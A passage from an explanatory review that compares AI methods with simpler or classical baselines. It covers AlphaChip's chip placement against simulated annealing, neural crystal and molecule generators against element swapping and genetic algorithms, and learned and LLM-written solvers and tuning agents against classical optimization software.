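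Most people in this dispute have a stake in it. Goldie and colleagues built AlphaChip, Kahng co-developed RePlAce, and Markov was a senior employee of Synopsys, which sells competing software. Goldie and colleagues complain that Markov did not disclose that job or that he co-wrote the internal Google paper.

### The objections to the public test

Goldie and colleagues say that the 2023 study did not test their method, because it skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, stopped training too early and relied on old chip technology. They also reject its finding that AlphaChip benefited from layouts made by commercial software. Cheng and colleagues designed the updated study to answer these objections, and it went through two rounds of peer review.

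The pre-training objection was fair, since learning from earlier chips is supposed to be AlphaChip's main advantage. In Google's tests on Ariane, a network trained from scratch needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one reached in six. But in 2023 Google had not yet released a pre-trained model, and it said in its documentation that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the published ones. In August 2024 Google released a model pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on their test chips, it usually beat training from scratch, and it succeeded on a 532-macro design where training from scratch failed. But it was no faster than training from scratch on the ordinary Ariane designs, and it still did not beat annealing overall.

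The part of this objection about pre-training still stands. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that Google advises users to pre-train on blocks from their own field. Google can pre-train on several generations of its own TPUs. The UCSD group had no such library, so it pre-trained its own model on altered copies of the same design, and that model did worse than Google's.

The 2023 study used eight GPUs and 26 processes to generate practice games, while the *Nature* paper used 16 GPUs and 512 processes. The updated study used 256 processes but still eight GPUs. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Google's team, which recommends the eight-GPU setup and says that extra processes speed up training without improving the final layout. Goldie and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that more GPUs help, but the experiment they reproduce used at most eight. The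 objection that the study used too little computing power is mostly answered, although nobody outside Google has published a test with all 16 GPUs.

To give training more time to converge, Cheng and colleagues ran up to 400 rounds, twice the number Google suggests, and restarted failed runs at least twice. Runs with the pre-trained model took 36 to 189 hours, much longer than the six-hour limit in the *Nature* paper, even allowing for their hardware, which was about 2.6 times slower than Google's on Ariane. Some runs failed even though an identical run, with the same random seed on the same machine, had succeeded.

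The objection about commercial layouts is that Google's code grouped the standard cells using positions from commercial design software, a step the *Nature* paper left out. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues found that using these positions shortened the final wires by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues replied that the test was contrived, because Cheng's group had piled all the components on one spot instead of leaving the positions out. On a newer TPU block, Goldie's group got slightly shorter wires without the positions. The updated study also found wires about 5% shorter without them on a 7-nanometre Ariane. Leaving the step out made the paper harder to reproduce, but the positions probably do not explain AlphaChip's results.

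Google designs its chips at 7 nanometres and below, where wires become congested at lower densities. Cheng and colleagues therefore added tests using a 7-nanometre technology built for academic research and Google's public 7-nanometre version of Ariane. This addresses the complaint about the age of the technology, but the test chips are still not TPU blocks.

### What the updated test found

The updated study also improved the annealer. It runs 80 copies in parallel and stops nine times to replace the weaker layouts with copies of the eight best. With a quarter of the processors, it found layouts at least as good as the 2023 version's.

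Cheng and colleagues compared simulated annealing with the pre-trained AlphaChip on three chip designs, each in three technologies. Annealing got a lower proxy cost in six of the nine cases and shorter final wires in seven. AlphaChip got a lower proxy cost in all three versions of MemPool Group, the design with the most macros and cells, and better total negative slack in most of the nine cases.

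That timing advantage is weak evidence because timing varies so much between runs. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, ten annealing runs that differed only in their random seed had total negative slack between 37 and 141 nanoseconds. Nine AlphaChip runs from scratch ranged from 60 to 355. Neither method optimizes timing. Wirelength varied much less, and annealing's wires were 11% shorter on average.

AlphaChip and annealing differ far more in cost than in score. For BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, AlphaChip took 64 hours on eight GPUs and five extra servers, while annealing took 11 hours on one server. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, AlphaChip's run cost about $2,100 and annealing's cost $36. Cadence's commercial program finished in 20 minutes, and it produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the finished-chip measures in five of the six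 cases with larger designs.

Google had published a proxy cost of 0.787 for its own version of Ariane. The UCSD group's AlphaChip runs on that design got a lower cost, so the group was probably running the system correctly.

| Method | Proxy cost (lower is better) | Estimated wirelength | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing | 0.750 | 0.804 m | 11 hours |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.761 | 0.939 m | 55 hours |
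| AlphaChip, from scratch | 0.772 | 0.958 m | 38 hours |
| Cadence's program | 0.946 | 0.745 m | About 1 minute |
| Human expert | 1.126 | 0.931 m | Not given |
| RePlAce | 1.219 | 0.952 m | About 2 minutes |

Annealing beat AlphaChip by only 1.4% on the proxy cost, but its wires were 14% shorter. Cadence's program produced the shortest wires of all, though its proxy cost was much worse because of higher density and congestion. Google's public file lacks the data needed to measure timing or power, so the layouts can't be compared on either.

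Cheng and colleagues made the 532-macro design by joining four copies of this one. Annealing again had the lower proxy cost and 12% shorter wires, and it ran for 10 hours compared with AlphaChip's 189.

### What rests on Google's private chips

Google's strongest argument is that it uses AlphaChip's layouts in its chips. Goldie and colleagues count 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, as well as seven in Google's Axion processors. Markov suggests that Google may be using the tool on blocks that do not limit a chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project and the TPU engineers took a long time to trust the layouts. Google's use of the layouts is persuasive evidence that they are good, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning was necessary, because it does not show how well a strong annealer would have done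 on the same blocks.

In May 2020, Google ran a blind study of chip layouts for 20 TPU blocks. For each block, the engineer in charge ranked anonymous layouts by final quality, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. It also came first more often than the human experts did. Licence terms prevent Google from naming the programs, and Google does not report comparing AlphaChip with annealing.

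These results seem to contradict the public test, where a commercial program did very well. Improvements to the software after 2020 don't explain this well, because Cheng and colleagues got similar layouts from the 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions of Cadence's program. AlphaChip may do better on TPU blocks after training on many similar ones. Only Google could test this, by releasing some of those blocks or publishing a comparison with the stronger annealer.

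Google's production system used both methods at first. Mirhoseini and colleagues ran simulated annealing on AlphaChip's layouts as a finishing step, which shortened the wires by about 1% on average. They later replaced annealing with a faster routine that only adjusts the orientation of the macros.

*Nature* has let the paper stand. In September 2023 it added a note warning readers that it was investigating the performance claims. Goldie and colleagues say the investigation ended in their favour in April 2024, and they quote an editor who wrote that little needed correcting. In September 2024 *Nature* published an addendum by the original team and removed the note. Markov replies that the addendum mostly repeats old arguments and adds results for only one private block. He also raises allegations of research misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny, saying that *Nature* found his concerns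 to be without merit. *Nature* was deciding whether the paper needed correcting, so its decision does not show which method lays out chips better.

### AlphaChip and its rivals in 2026

As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by an outside group. Goldie and colleagues say that a second team at Google replicated them before releasing the code. Outside researchers have repeated the UCSD annealing results, and the code, data and scripts are public. Outside Google, the chip company MediaTek has extended AlphaChip for its most advanced chips, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

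The public test's main comparison left out the version of AlphaChip that Google now recommends. That version, described by Jiang, Songhori and colleagues (2021) in *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the springs with DREAMPlace, a conventional placement program that runs on GPUs. Cheng and colleagues left it out because they wanted to test the original claims. They tried it at a reviewer's suggestion, but the reviewers later advised against including the results in the journal paper. If DREAMPlace does improve the layouts, some of the credit will belong to a program that does not learn from earlier chips.

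Newer methods try to fix AlphaChip's weaknesses. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that AlphaChip learns inefficiently because its only reward comes at the end, and argues for learning the reward from experts' layouts. *RollPlace* (2026) evaluates a move with Monte Carlo rollouts, which play the placement through to the end. It is hard to say how such methods compare with annealing on real chips. Cheng and colleagues found that papers on reinforcement learning for placement since 2021 mostly used older contest designs and did not report measurements after routing. Markov cites a 2024 study that compared finished layouts from seven methods, in which the machine-learning methods did worse than RePlAce and two programs related to DREAMPlace.

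## Do neural models find more new materials and molecules than simple search?

Neural networks that generate new crystals have not clearly beaten the older method of swapping elements in known crystals. In a 2025 comparison, swapping produced new crystals that passed the standard stability test three times as often as the best of four neural generators did. Networks that estimate which candidate crystals are worth checking are more clearly useful, and they help both older and newer methods. For drug-like molecules, a simple evolutionary search did about as well as the best neural generator on a standard benchmark.

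Searches for new materials and molecules, like searches for chip layouts, rely on a score that a computer can calculate. The real test takes place in a laboratory and is much slower.

### What makes a predicted crystal stable

Researchers estimate a crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for calculating how electrons behave in a material. A crystal is stable only if no mixture of other crystals made from the same atoms has a lower energy.

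Suppose the pure elements A and B have energy zero, and a known compound AB has an energy of −1 electronvolt (eV) per atom. The four atoms of a proposed compound, A₃B, could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of A, for a total of −2 eV, or −0.5 eV per atom. If DFT gives A₃B an energy of −0.45 eV per atom, it is 0.05 eV per atom above that mixture and will tend to break down into it. If DFT gives −0.55 eV per atom, A₃B counts as stable, and later candidates are compared with it too. The lowest energies that known crystals and their mixtures can reach make up the *convex hull*, and a candidate's *energy above the hull* is how far its energy is above that limit.

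Passing this test does not make a crystal a useful discovery. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, argue that a predicted material should be credible, novel and useful. The hull test measures only credibility, and does so imperfectly, because the calculation applies at absolute zero and chemists have made many compounds that DFT places above the hull. Novelty depends on which list of known crystals researchers check, and on whether they count a minor variation of a known compound as new. A useful material must have a property that somebody wants, such as hardness or the ability to conduct ions in a battery.

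### GNoME's network worked as a filter

Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, announced that DeepMind's system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones. The 2.2 million are crystals below the hull of the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals. Many of them are unstable relative to other new crystals, and the 380,000 are those that remain on the hull after GNoME's own crystals are added.

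GNoME's neural network filtered candidate crystals rather than generating them. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* (2026), most of the candidate structures came from replacing all or some of the atoms of one element in a known crystal with another element. The network then estimated which structures were likely to be stable. In a second approach, the network judged chemical formulas without any structure, and a conventional random structure search arranged the atoms for the formulas that passed. Slides by Aykol (2024), a member of the GNoME team, show the same order: proposals, filtering by the model, then confirmation with DFT. The DFT results became training data for the next round of filtering.

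*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), the *Nature* paper on GNoME, reports that decades of experiments had catalogued 20,000 crystals that DFT finds stable, and that simple substitutions checked with DFT had raised the total to 48,000 before GNoME. GNoME then increased it about ninefold. These counts do not show how much of that increase came from the network and how much from a very large number of DFT calculations. Separating the two would require testing plain substitution with the same number of calculations.

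Cheetham and Seshadri drew ten entries at random from DeepMind's list of 384,870 stable structures and matched all ten to known types of structure, nine of them with a different symmetry. With a sample this small, all ten would match known types about 6% of the time even if a quarter of the list had entirely new structures. But the two chemists also read through 250 entries in a smaller published subset and found no strikingly novel compounds.

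They also found that about 42,000 entries, or 11% of the list, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, so nobody is likely to build anything from its compounds.

The most common problem they describe is disorder. GNoME's DyHo₂Rh₉, for example, puts the metals dysprosium and holmium in separate fixed positions. The two are so similar that in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random, which would make the compound a variant of a known type. DFT calculates energies at absolute zero, where the ordered version can have the lowest energy, but at the temperatures where chemists make crystals, entropy favours the random mixture.

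A search that begins by substituting similar elements can be expected to produce near-copies of known crystals. These near-copies are therefore a weakness of how GNoME sets up the search more than of its network, although a network trained on DFT will also learn DFT's mistakes. Cheetham and Seshadri still think the approach is sound, because the overall compositions it proposes are credible.

### Element swapping against four generators

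More recent systems use a network to generate the crystals themselves. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) compared four of these generators with two simpler methods.

*Random enumeration* picks one of 1,783 known structure types and three to five elements at random. It then tries every way of assigning the elements to positions in the structure and keeps the formulas whose electric charges can balance. Manganese, iron and sulphur can be assigned to the spinel structure in six ways, and only Mn₂FeS₄ and Fe₂MnS₄ pass.

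*Ion exchange* starts from a known stable crystal and replaces one or more of its ions with others that often occupy the same position in known crystals. For example, it might turn CaTiO₃ into SrTiO₃ or SrZrS₃. The substitution probabilities come from a statistical model of an experimental database, so the method learns from data but does not use a neural network.

Among the generators, CrystaLLM is a language model that writes crystal files. FTCP encodes known crystals as points in a numerical space and decodes nearby points into new crystals. CDVAE and Microsoft's MatterGen are diffusion models, which start from a random arrangement of atoms and refine it step by step. The versions in the main comparison were all trained on the same 45,231 crystals. From each method, Szymanski and Bartel collected 500 crystals that were not in the Materials Project and calculated their energies with DFT.

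| Method | New, out of all generated | Stable, out of new | Within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull | Stable after a learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random enumeration | 98.6% | 1.4% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Ion exchange | 72.4% | 9.2% | 58.4% | 15.2% |
| CrystaLLM | 98.2% | 2.4% | 12.8% | 17.0% |
| CDVAE | 96.0% | 1.8% | 11.2% | 3.8–8.8% |
| FTCP | 38.2% | 2.0% | 20.0% | 22.4% |
| MatterGen | 91.8% | 3.0% | 17.8% | 3.8–8.8% |

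(For the last column, the paper gives only a range for the two diffusion models.)

Ion exchange produced 46 stable crystals out of 500 and MatterGen produced 15, a gap too large to be chance. The order of the other methods is less certain because they produced only 7 to 12 each. Ion exchange also leads when the total includes candidates that turned out not to be new. About 6.7 of every 100 crystals it generated were both new and stable, compared with 2.8 for MatterGen and 0.8 for FTCP.

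Training on a much larger database raised MatterGen's stability rate from 3.0% to 5.4%, which narrowed the gap with ion exchange but did not close it. Ion exchange can only place new elements in known structures, whereas 7.2% of MatterGen's crystals and 8.2% of CDVAE's matched no structure type in the library. None of those unfamiliar structures was stable, so this advantage had not yet led to a plausible material.

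### The learned filter helped every method

Szymanski and Bartel then added a filter, CHGNet, a neural network that estimates a crystal's energy in seconds. They ran DFT only on crystals that CHGNet predicted to be stable. The stability rate of random enumeration rose from 1.4% to 7.6%, more than twice MatterGen's unfiltered rate. The rates for FTCP and CrystaLLM rose even more and passed that of ion exchange.

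The diffusion models gained least from the filter, probably because they often produce crystals unlike those CHGNet was trained on. CHGNet's average error was about 0.155 eV per atom on their crystals, compared with 0.047 on those from ion exchange. The filter therefore works best on crystals similar to known materials, where ion exchange also works best.

These results suggest that using the network as a filter was the right choice for GNoME. A filter only needs to rank candidates, and its mistakes do little harm because DFT checks whatever passes. But a filter cannot recover a good crystal that no method proposed.

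Szymanski and Bartel also searched for materials with particular properties, such as a band gap (the energy an electron needs before it can carry current) of about 3 eV. FTCP came within 0.5 eV of this target in 61.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% for ion exchange, 21.4% for random enumeration with a learned filter and 11.2% for random enumeration alone. But only 3.0% of FTCP's crystals were stable, compared with 15.2% for ion exchange. If stability and band gap were independent, ion exchange would produce about three times as many crystals as FTCP that were both stable and close to the target.

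The other target was a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of at least 300 gigapascals. Random enumeration with a learned filter did best at 15.4%, followed by FTCP at 9.2%, ion exchange at 8.6% and plain random enumeration at 3.0%. Few known crystals are this stiff, so FTCP had few examples to learn from. It was the only generative model in either test, and a stronger one might have done better.

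### MatterGen's own comparisons

The MatterGen paper, *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025), reports that, compared with earlier generators, MatterGen more than doubled the share of generated crystals that were stable, unique and new. After extra training for a chosen set of elements, it also often produced more such crystals than substitution or random structure search.

The first claim compares MatterGen only with other neural models. The second compares it with search baselines, but need not conflict with Szymanski and Bartel's result. They let every method choose its own chemistry, so ion exchange could work with families that have many known members, such as oxides. When the elements are fixed in advance, there may be few good templates, which gives an advantage to a generator that does not need them. Szymanski and Bartel also did not use MatterGen's ability to specialize.

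The headline rates differ mainly because the studies define stability differently. According to Szymanski and Bartel, MatterGen's published rate was about 38%, with any crystal within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull counted as stable. By that standard, MatterGen scored 17.8% in their own test and ion exchange scored 58.4%.

### A larger reference database changes the ranking

In *LeMat-GenBench*, Betala, Gleason and colleagues (2025) tested 12 generators, most with 2,500 crystals each, against a database of about five million known and computed structures. They estimated energies with three neural networks instead of DFT. Fewer than 1% of each generator's crystals were stable, unique and new. The best generator, PLaID++, produced 22 such crystals out of 2,500, while MatterGen produced two, random enumeration three and ion exchange one.

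Much of the earlier success evidently depended on comparing the generated crystals with only a small set of competitors. When Betala and colleagues judged PLaID++ against the roughly 45,000 crystals that the generators had trained on, 27.2% of its output counted as stable. Against the larger database, 6.4% did.

Ion exchange lost its lead because only 1.4% of its crystals were new. Its candidates came from an earlier published collection of stable compounds, and the large database already contained nearly all of them. Novelty tests put any heavily used method at a disadvantage. Ion exchange may have few easy discoveries left, but how well a fresh run would do cannot be judged from this sample.

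Random enumeration did surprisingly well under the looser standard, which also counts crystals up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. Its rate for unique and new crystals was 14.1%, behind MatterGen's 15.8% but ahead of the other 11 generators. Betala and colleagues conclude that the best generators balance stability and novelty better than either baseline, but MatterGen's lead of 1.7 percentage points over random enumeration is weak evidence for that.

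Two details of the setup favoured random enumeration. CHGNet had already filtered its candidates, so the search did use a neural network. Many of the generators also submitted crystals whose atoms had not settled into their lowest-energy positions. When Betala and colleagues let the atoms settle, the result for the generator DiffCSP rose from 8.2% to 19.4% on one of the three energy models.

Some researchers now use both simple search and neural models. *Data-Driven Crystal Structure Prediction for Ternary Metal Chalcogenides* (2025) takes candidates from element substitution and from a text-guided diffusion model, then removes the duplicates.

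### Making the crystals

Predicted crystals do not always prove to be new materials when tested in the laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that plans recipes with machine learning, heats the powders and analyses the products with X-rays. The paper originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 predicted targets in 17 days.

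Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found that about two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the ordered crystals that the A-Lab was trying to make, and that most of the rest were already in the literature. The corrected paper lists 36 successes out of 57 targets and four more results as inconclusive. It also explains that "new" meant new to the laboratory's algorithms, and that partly disordered products counted as successes. Its title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel". The A-Lab made many of the compounds it aimed for, but the work is poor evidence that it discovered materials.

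MatterGen's best-known laboratory result has a similar weakness. Its team proposed TaCr₂O₆ and had it made, and the measured bulk modulus was within 20% of the prediction. But *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that chemists had already made a disordered form of the compound in 1971.

Di Gianluca's group at the University of Florida tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and held some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week. Only three, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were new to the literature and formed an ordered structure predicted to be stable. Ten formed disordered relatives of the predicted crystal, and 11 separated into other substances. Slower methods might have produced some of the compounds that failed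 to form, so three out of 34 is probably an underestimate.

This low rate is a problem for every search that uses DFT as its verifier, with or without a neural network. Filtering out compounds that are likely to be disordered could help. The group used a published model that estimates the chance of disorder from a compound's formula alone. The model's estimate was above 50% for nine of the ten disordered compounds and 20% or less for each of the three new compounds.

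The choice of chemistry may matter even more. In an earlier study, Gautier and colleagues searched only one well-understood family of compounds and built candidates by analogy with known ones. They tried to make 16, and 15 formed as predicted. Narayan and colleagues tried to make 15 predicted sulphides and selenides, and none formed.

### Genetic algorithms for molecules

A drug-like molecule is easier to represent than a crystal because it can be drawn as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as links. A genetic algorithm can run an evolutionary search over these graphs. *GuacaMol* (2018), a benchmark paper, gives the settings of one widely used version. The algorithm starts with the 100 best-scoring molecules in a database. In each round, it draws 200 parents, favoring molecules with higher scores and allowing repeats. Crossover then joins a piece of one parent to a piece of another,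 and half the time a mutation also changes the result, for example by adding or replacing an atom.

Producing valid new molecules is easy because free software can check whether a molecule obeys the rules of bonding. *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation* (Tripp and Hernández-Lobato, 2023) includes a method that adds one carbon atom to a known molecule. All of the method's molecules were valid, and over 99.8% were new and distinct, about the same as for ten neural generators. Validity and novelty scores alone are therefore weak evidence of a generator's quality.

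Finding a molecule with a high score is a harder test. *Sample Efficiency Matters* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) compared 25 methods on 23 tasks, such as matching a target drug while changing some of its properties. Each method could evaluate at most 10,000 molecules per run. The benchmark tracks the average score of the ten best molecules found so far, so methods that find good molecules early do better. The maximum total across all tasks is 23.

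REINVENT, a neural network from 2017 that writes molecules as strings of text and improves by reinforcement learning, came first with a score of 14.196. The genetic algorithm on graphs came second with 13.751, and three of the top five methods used no neural network. A tree search on molecular graphs, which also uses no neural network, came second to last. But scoring random molecules from a library beat five neural methods, including the one that came last.

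Tripp and Hernández-Lobato then ran almost the same genetic algorithm, but made five new molecules per round instead of about 100, which allowed about 2,000 rounds within the same 10,000 evaluations. The total rose to 14.708, ahead of every method in the original comparison.

Despite the genetic algorithm's overall lead over REINVENT, each method won 11 tasks and they tied on one. On one task, matching a given chemical formula, the genetic algorithm scored 0.582 and REINVENT 0.021, a gap larger than the overall lead. The genetic algorithm tended to win where the score depends on the molecule's formula, while REINVENT won all three tasks that predict activity against a disease target. The two seem about equal overall, and the best choice depends on the task.

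Tuning made a large difference in both studies. Gao and colleagues found that REINVENT worked best with one setting much higher than its inventors had suggested. Tripp and Hernández-Lobato attribute their result to weak tuning of earlier genetic algorithms rather than to a better method. They propose that reviewers should expect any new generator to either outperform a genetic algorithm or overcome one of its limitations. They also suggest, without testing it, that neural generators may do no better because they too mostly produce variants of the molecules they learned from.

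Both studies predate current language models, so they are weak evidence about the best generators of 2026. Their scores also come from formulas and simple predictive models, not from experiments. A budget of 10,000 evaluations is far more than most laboratories could run, and with only a few hundred, none of the methods Gao and colleagues tested could solve more than a few of the easiest tasks.

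## Do AI systems beat classical optimization software?

Neural networks trained to solve routing and scheduling problems directly have mostly lost to conventional software, by wide margins on large problems. Language models that write a new program for each problem do much better. In November 2026, a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra proved solutions optimal for three problems that commercial software had left open for years. The programs these agents write are largely conventional searches, so the network contributes by designing the search.

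Scores are easier to trust for optimization problems than for chips or materials, because a program can often check them exactly. For example, it can add up the length of a delivery route in a fraction of a second.

### Routes, schedules and whole numbers

Optimization software looks for the best combination of many separate decisions. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. In vehicle routing, several vans of limited capacity share the customers. In job-shop scheduling, work is assigned to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. The number of combinations grows very quickly. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, and 20 allow about 6 × 10¹⁶.

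People can write many of these problems as *mixed-integer programs*, in which the goal and the constraints are linear formulas and some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Suppose a van can carry 10 kg. Parcel A weighs 6 kg and earns €9, while parcels B and C each weigh 5 kg and earn €7. A *greedy algorithm*, which always takes whatever looks best at the moment, loads A because it earns the most per kilogram. Nothing else fits, so the van earns €9, whereas loading B and C would earn €14.

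To prove that €14 is the maximum, a solver temporarily allows fractions of parcels. The best load is then all of A and four fifths of B, which earns €14.60. This is an upper limit for whole parcels too, and the payments are in whole euros, so €14 is optimal. On harder problems, the first limit is too high to prove that the best solution is optimal. The solver then splits the problem into cases, such as "A loaded" and "A not loaded", and uses the limit for each case to rule cases out, as the global solvers described earlier do for packings.

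Companies sell general solvers of this kind, such as Gurobi, CPLEX and Xpress. Xpress narrowly beat AlphaEvolve's packing records. SCIP and HiGHS are open-source alternatives. For the most studied problems, researchers have also written specialized programs, such as LKH-3 for round trips and HGS for vehicle routing. These programs usually find very good answers without proving them optimal.

MIPLIB, a public library, is the source of the standard test problems for general solvers. According to ojAlgo's *MIP Benchmark* (2026), the library labels a problem "easy" if at least one top solver can finish it within an hour, and it also contains problems that no solver has finished. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. When ojAlgo's developers tried several solvers on 148 fairly small problems, no solver handled all of them and each solved some that others could not, so a comparison with just one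 solver can mislead.

### Networks that solve the problem directly

An *independent set* is a group of points in a network with no links between them, like a guest list of people who don't know each other. The aim is to find the largest one. A simple greedy algorithm adds the person with the fewest acquaintances to the list, rules out those acquaintances, and repeats. A graph neural network passes information between linked points and learns to predict which ones belong in the set. Maria Chiara Angelini and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi compared the two approaches in 2022, and their paper's title gives the result: "Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms" on problems like this one.

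Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *FrontierCO*, ran a much broader test. They compared 16 learned solvers with the best classical program for each of eight types of problem, using examples from competitions and public collections. The easy examples were once challenging, but the best classical programs now handle them. The hard ones are either unsolved or very expensive to solve. Six of the eight types were:

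| Problem | Classical program | Easy examples | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | LKH-3 | 1,002–18,512 cities | 10,000–10,000,000 cities |
| Vehicle routing | HGS | 200–483 customers | 3,000–30,000 customers |
| Independent set | KaMIS | 1,404–7,995,464 points | 1,150–4,000 points |
| Placing facilities to serve customers | Gurobi | 1,000 facilities, 1,000 customers | 2,000 facilities, 2,000 customers |
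| Job-shop scheduling | CPLEX | 10–20 machines | 20–60 machines |
| Steiner tree (cheapest network joining given points) | SCIP-Jack | 7,565–71,184 points | 64–4,096 points |

The hard independent set and Steiner tree problems are smaller than the easy ones, but their irregular structure makes them difficult. Early neural studies of the travelling salesman problem commonly used 100 cities or fewer.

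Every solver had up to an hour per problem on one processor core, and the neural solvers also had a graphics processor. Feng and colleagues measured the gap between each answer's value and the best known value, as a share of the larger of the two. If the best known tour is 100 km long and a solver finds one of 125 km, the gap is 25/125, or 20%. A solver that returned no valid answer got a gap of 100%.

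The learned solvers did worse than the classical programs on every type of problem, by more than earlier studies had suggested. LEHD, a neural solver that builds a tour one city at a time, had reported a gap of 0.72% on a standard travelling salesman benchmark, but in this test its gap was 10% on the easy examples and 77% on the hard ones. Earlier studies typically trained a network on artificial maps of one size, such as 1,000 cities, and tested it on more maps of the same kind, whereas the new examples varied in size and structure. The 77% also includes examples that LEHD failed to solve. It needs ten million steps to build a tour of ten million cities, and it returned nothing within the hour.

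The scoring slightly favours the classical programs on some problems because, where no good reference answer existed, Feng and colleagues made one by running the classical solver for up to two hours. This advantage cannot explain LEHD's gap, though, because the travelling salesman examples come from long-established collections with published results.

### Strong and weak baselines on the same problem

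Feng and colleagues also tested two of the learned systems without their networks. DIFUSCO uses a diffusion model to propose tours, then improves them with 2-OPT, a simple routine that replaces two links in a tour if that makes it shorter. On the easy travelling salesman examples, the gap was 20.09% with 2-OPT alone and 4.19% with DIFUSCO. GCNN uses a network to choose which variable SCIP should split into cases next. On the easy facility problems, the gap was 6.50% with SCIP alone and 3.22% with the network added.

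Both networks clearly helped, but LKH-3 had a gap of only 0.03% on the same tours, and Gurobi had a gap of 0.00% on the same facility problems. A paper that compared DIFUSCO only with 2-OPT could correctly report a large improvement from machine learning without showing that a much better program already existed. It is still unclear whether a network can improve a program as strong as LKH-3.

Part of the weakness may come from graph networks sharing information only between neighbours. Feng and colleagues trained two graph networks to pick the extra junctions that a Steiner tree needs. The one trained on points in a plane, where nearby points tend to belong together, learned quickly, but the one trained on graphs without that geometry made no progress.

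Three of the systems that Feng and colleagues tested used a language model to write and revise a solver program. Their average gaps were 7% to 10% on the easy examples and 19% to 31% on the hard ones. However, FunSearch beat the best classical solver, HGS, on the hard vehicle routing problems, and an agent called Self-Refine beat the best classical solver, KaMIS, on the easy independent set problems.

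Both winning programs combine standard techniques. FunSearch's program repeatedly disturbs a set of routes and repairs it with local search. Self-Refine's program simplifies the network, then solves what remains exactly if it is small and otherwise combines good solutions from a pool. Simulated annealing was among the most common techniques across all the programs. The same agents did badly on the travelling salesman problem. Feng and colleagues suggest that the models knew many algorithms but could not reliably judge which would work, so their results depended heavily on which one they happened to write.

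### Tuning a small language model

Choosing the settings for training a neural network is also an optimization problem, and each candidate takes a lot of computation to score. Andrej Karpathy's program *autoresearch* gives this work to a language model, which edits the training code, runs it and tries again. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe et al., 2026) uses *autoresearch* to compare language-model agents with classical tuning methods.

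The methods tuned a language model with about 50 million parameters. Each trial trained it for five minutes, and each method ran three times, with 24 hours on one graphics processor per run. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. All methods started from Karpathy's settings, which scored about 0.991.

Most methods could change only 14 settings, such as the network's depth and learning rates, but some agents could edit the training code freely. Among the classical methods, TPE divides past trials into good and bad and proposes settings that are common among the good and rare among the bad. CMA-ES samples proposals from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. SMAC predicts scores with a collection of decision trees. Centaur, a hybrid, runs CMA-ES but on 30% of trials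 shows a language model the current state of the distribution and lets it propose the settings.

| Method | May change | Average best score | Variation between runs (±) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
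| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

Within the 14 settings, the classical methods clearly beat the agents. The agent in the last row did worse than random search because it made tiny changes and stayed close to where it started. LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict how well settings will do, explored widely. But 48% of its trials ran out of memory, almost as many as in random search, even though the model was shown which earlier trials had failed. TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid settings that ran out of memory.

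Letting the agent edit the code narrowed the gap. With Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, the agent was only 0.0002 behind TPE, about a tenth of the variation between TPE's runs. Three runs cannot separate results this close, so this is better read as a tie, although Ferreira and colleagues say the agent fell short of TPE. They also say that Centaur beats every classical method even with a tiny language model, but its lead in that case is also only 0.0002. Centaur's lead of 0.0029 with Opus 4.6 is more convincing.

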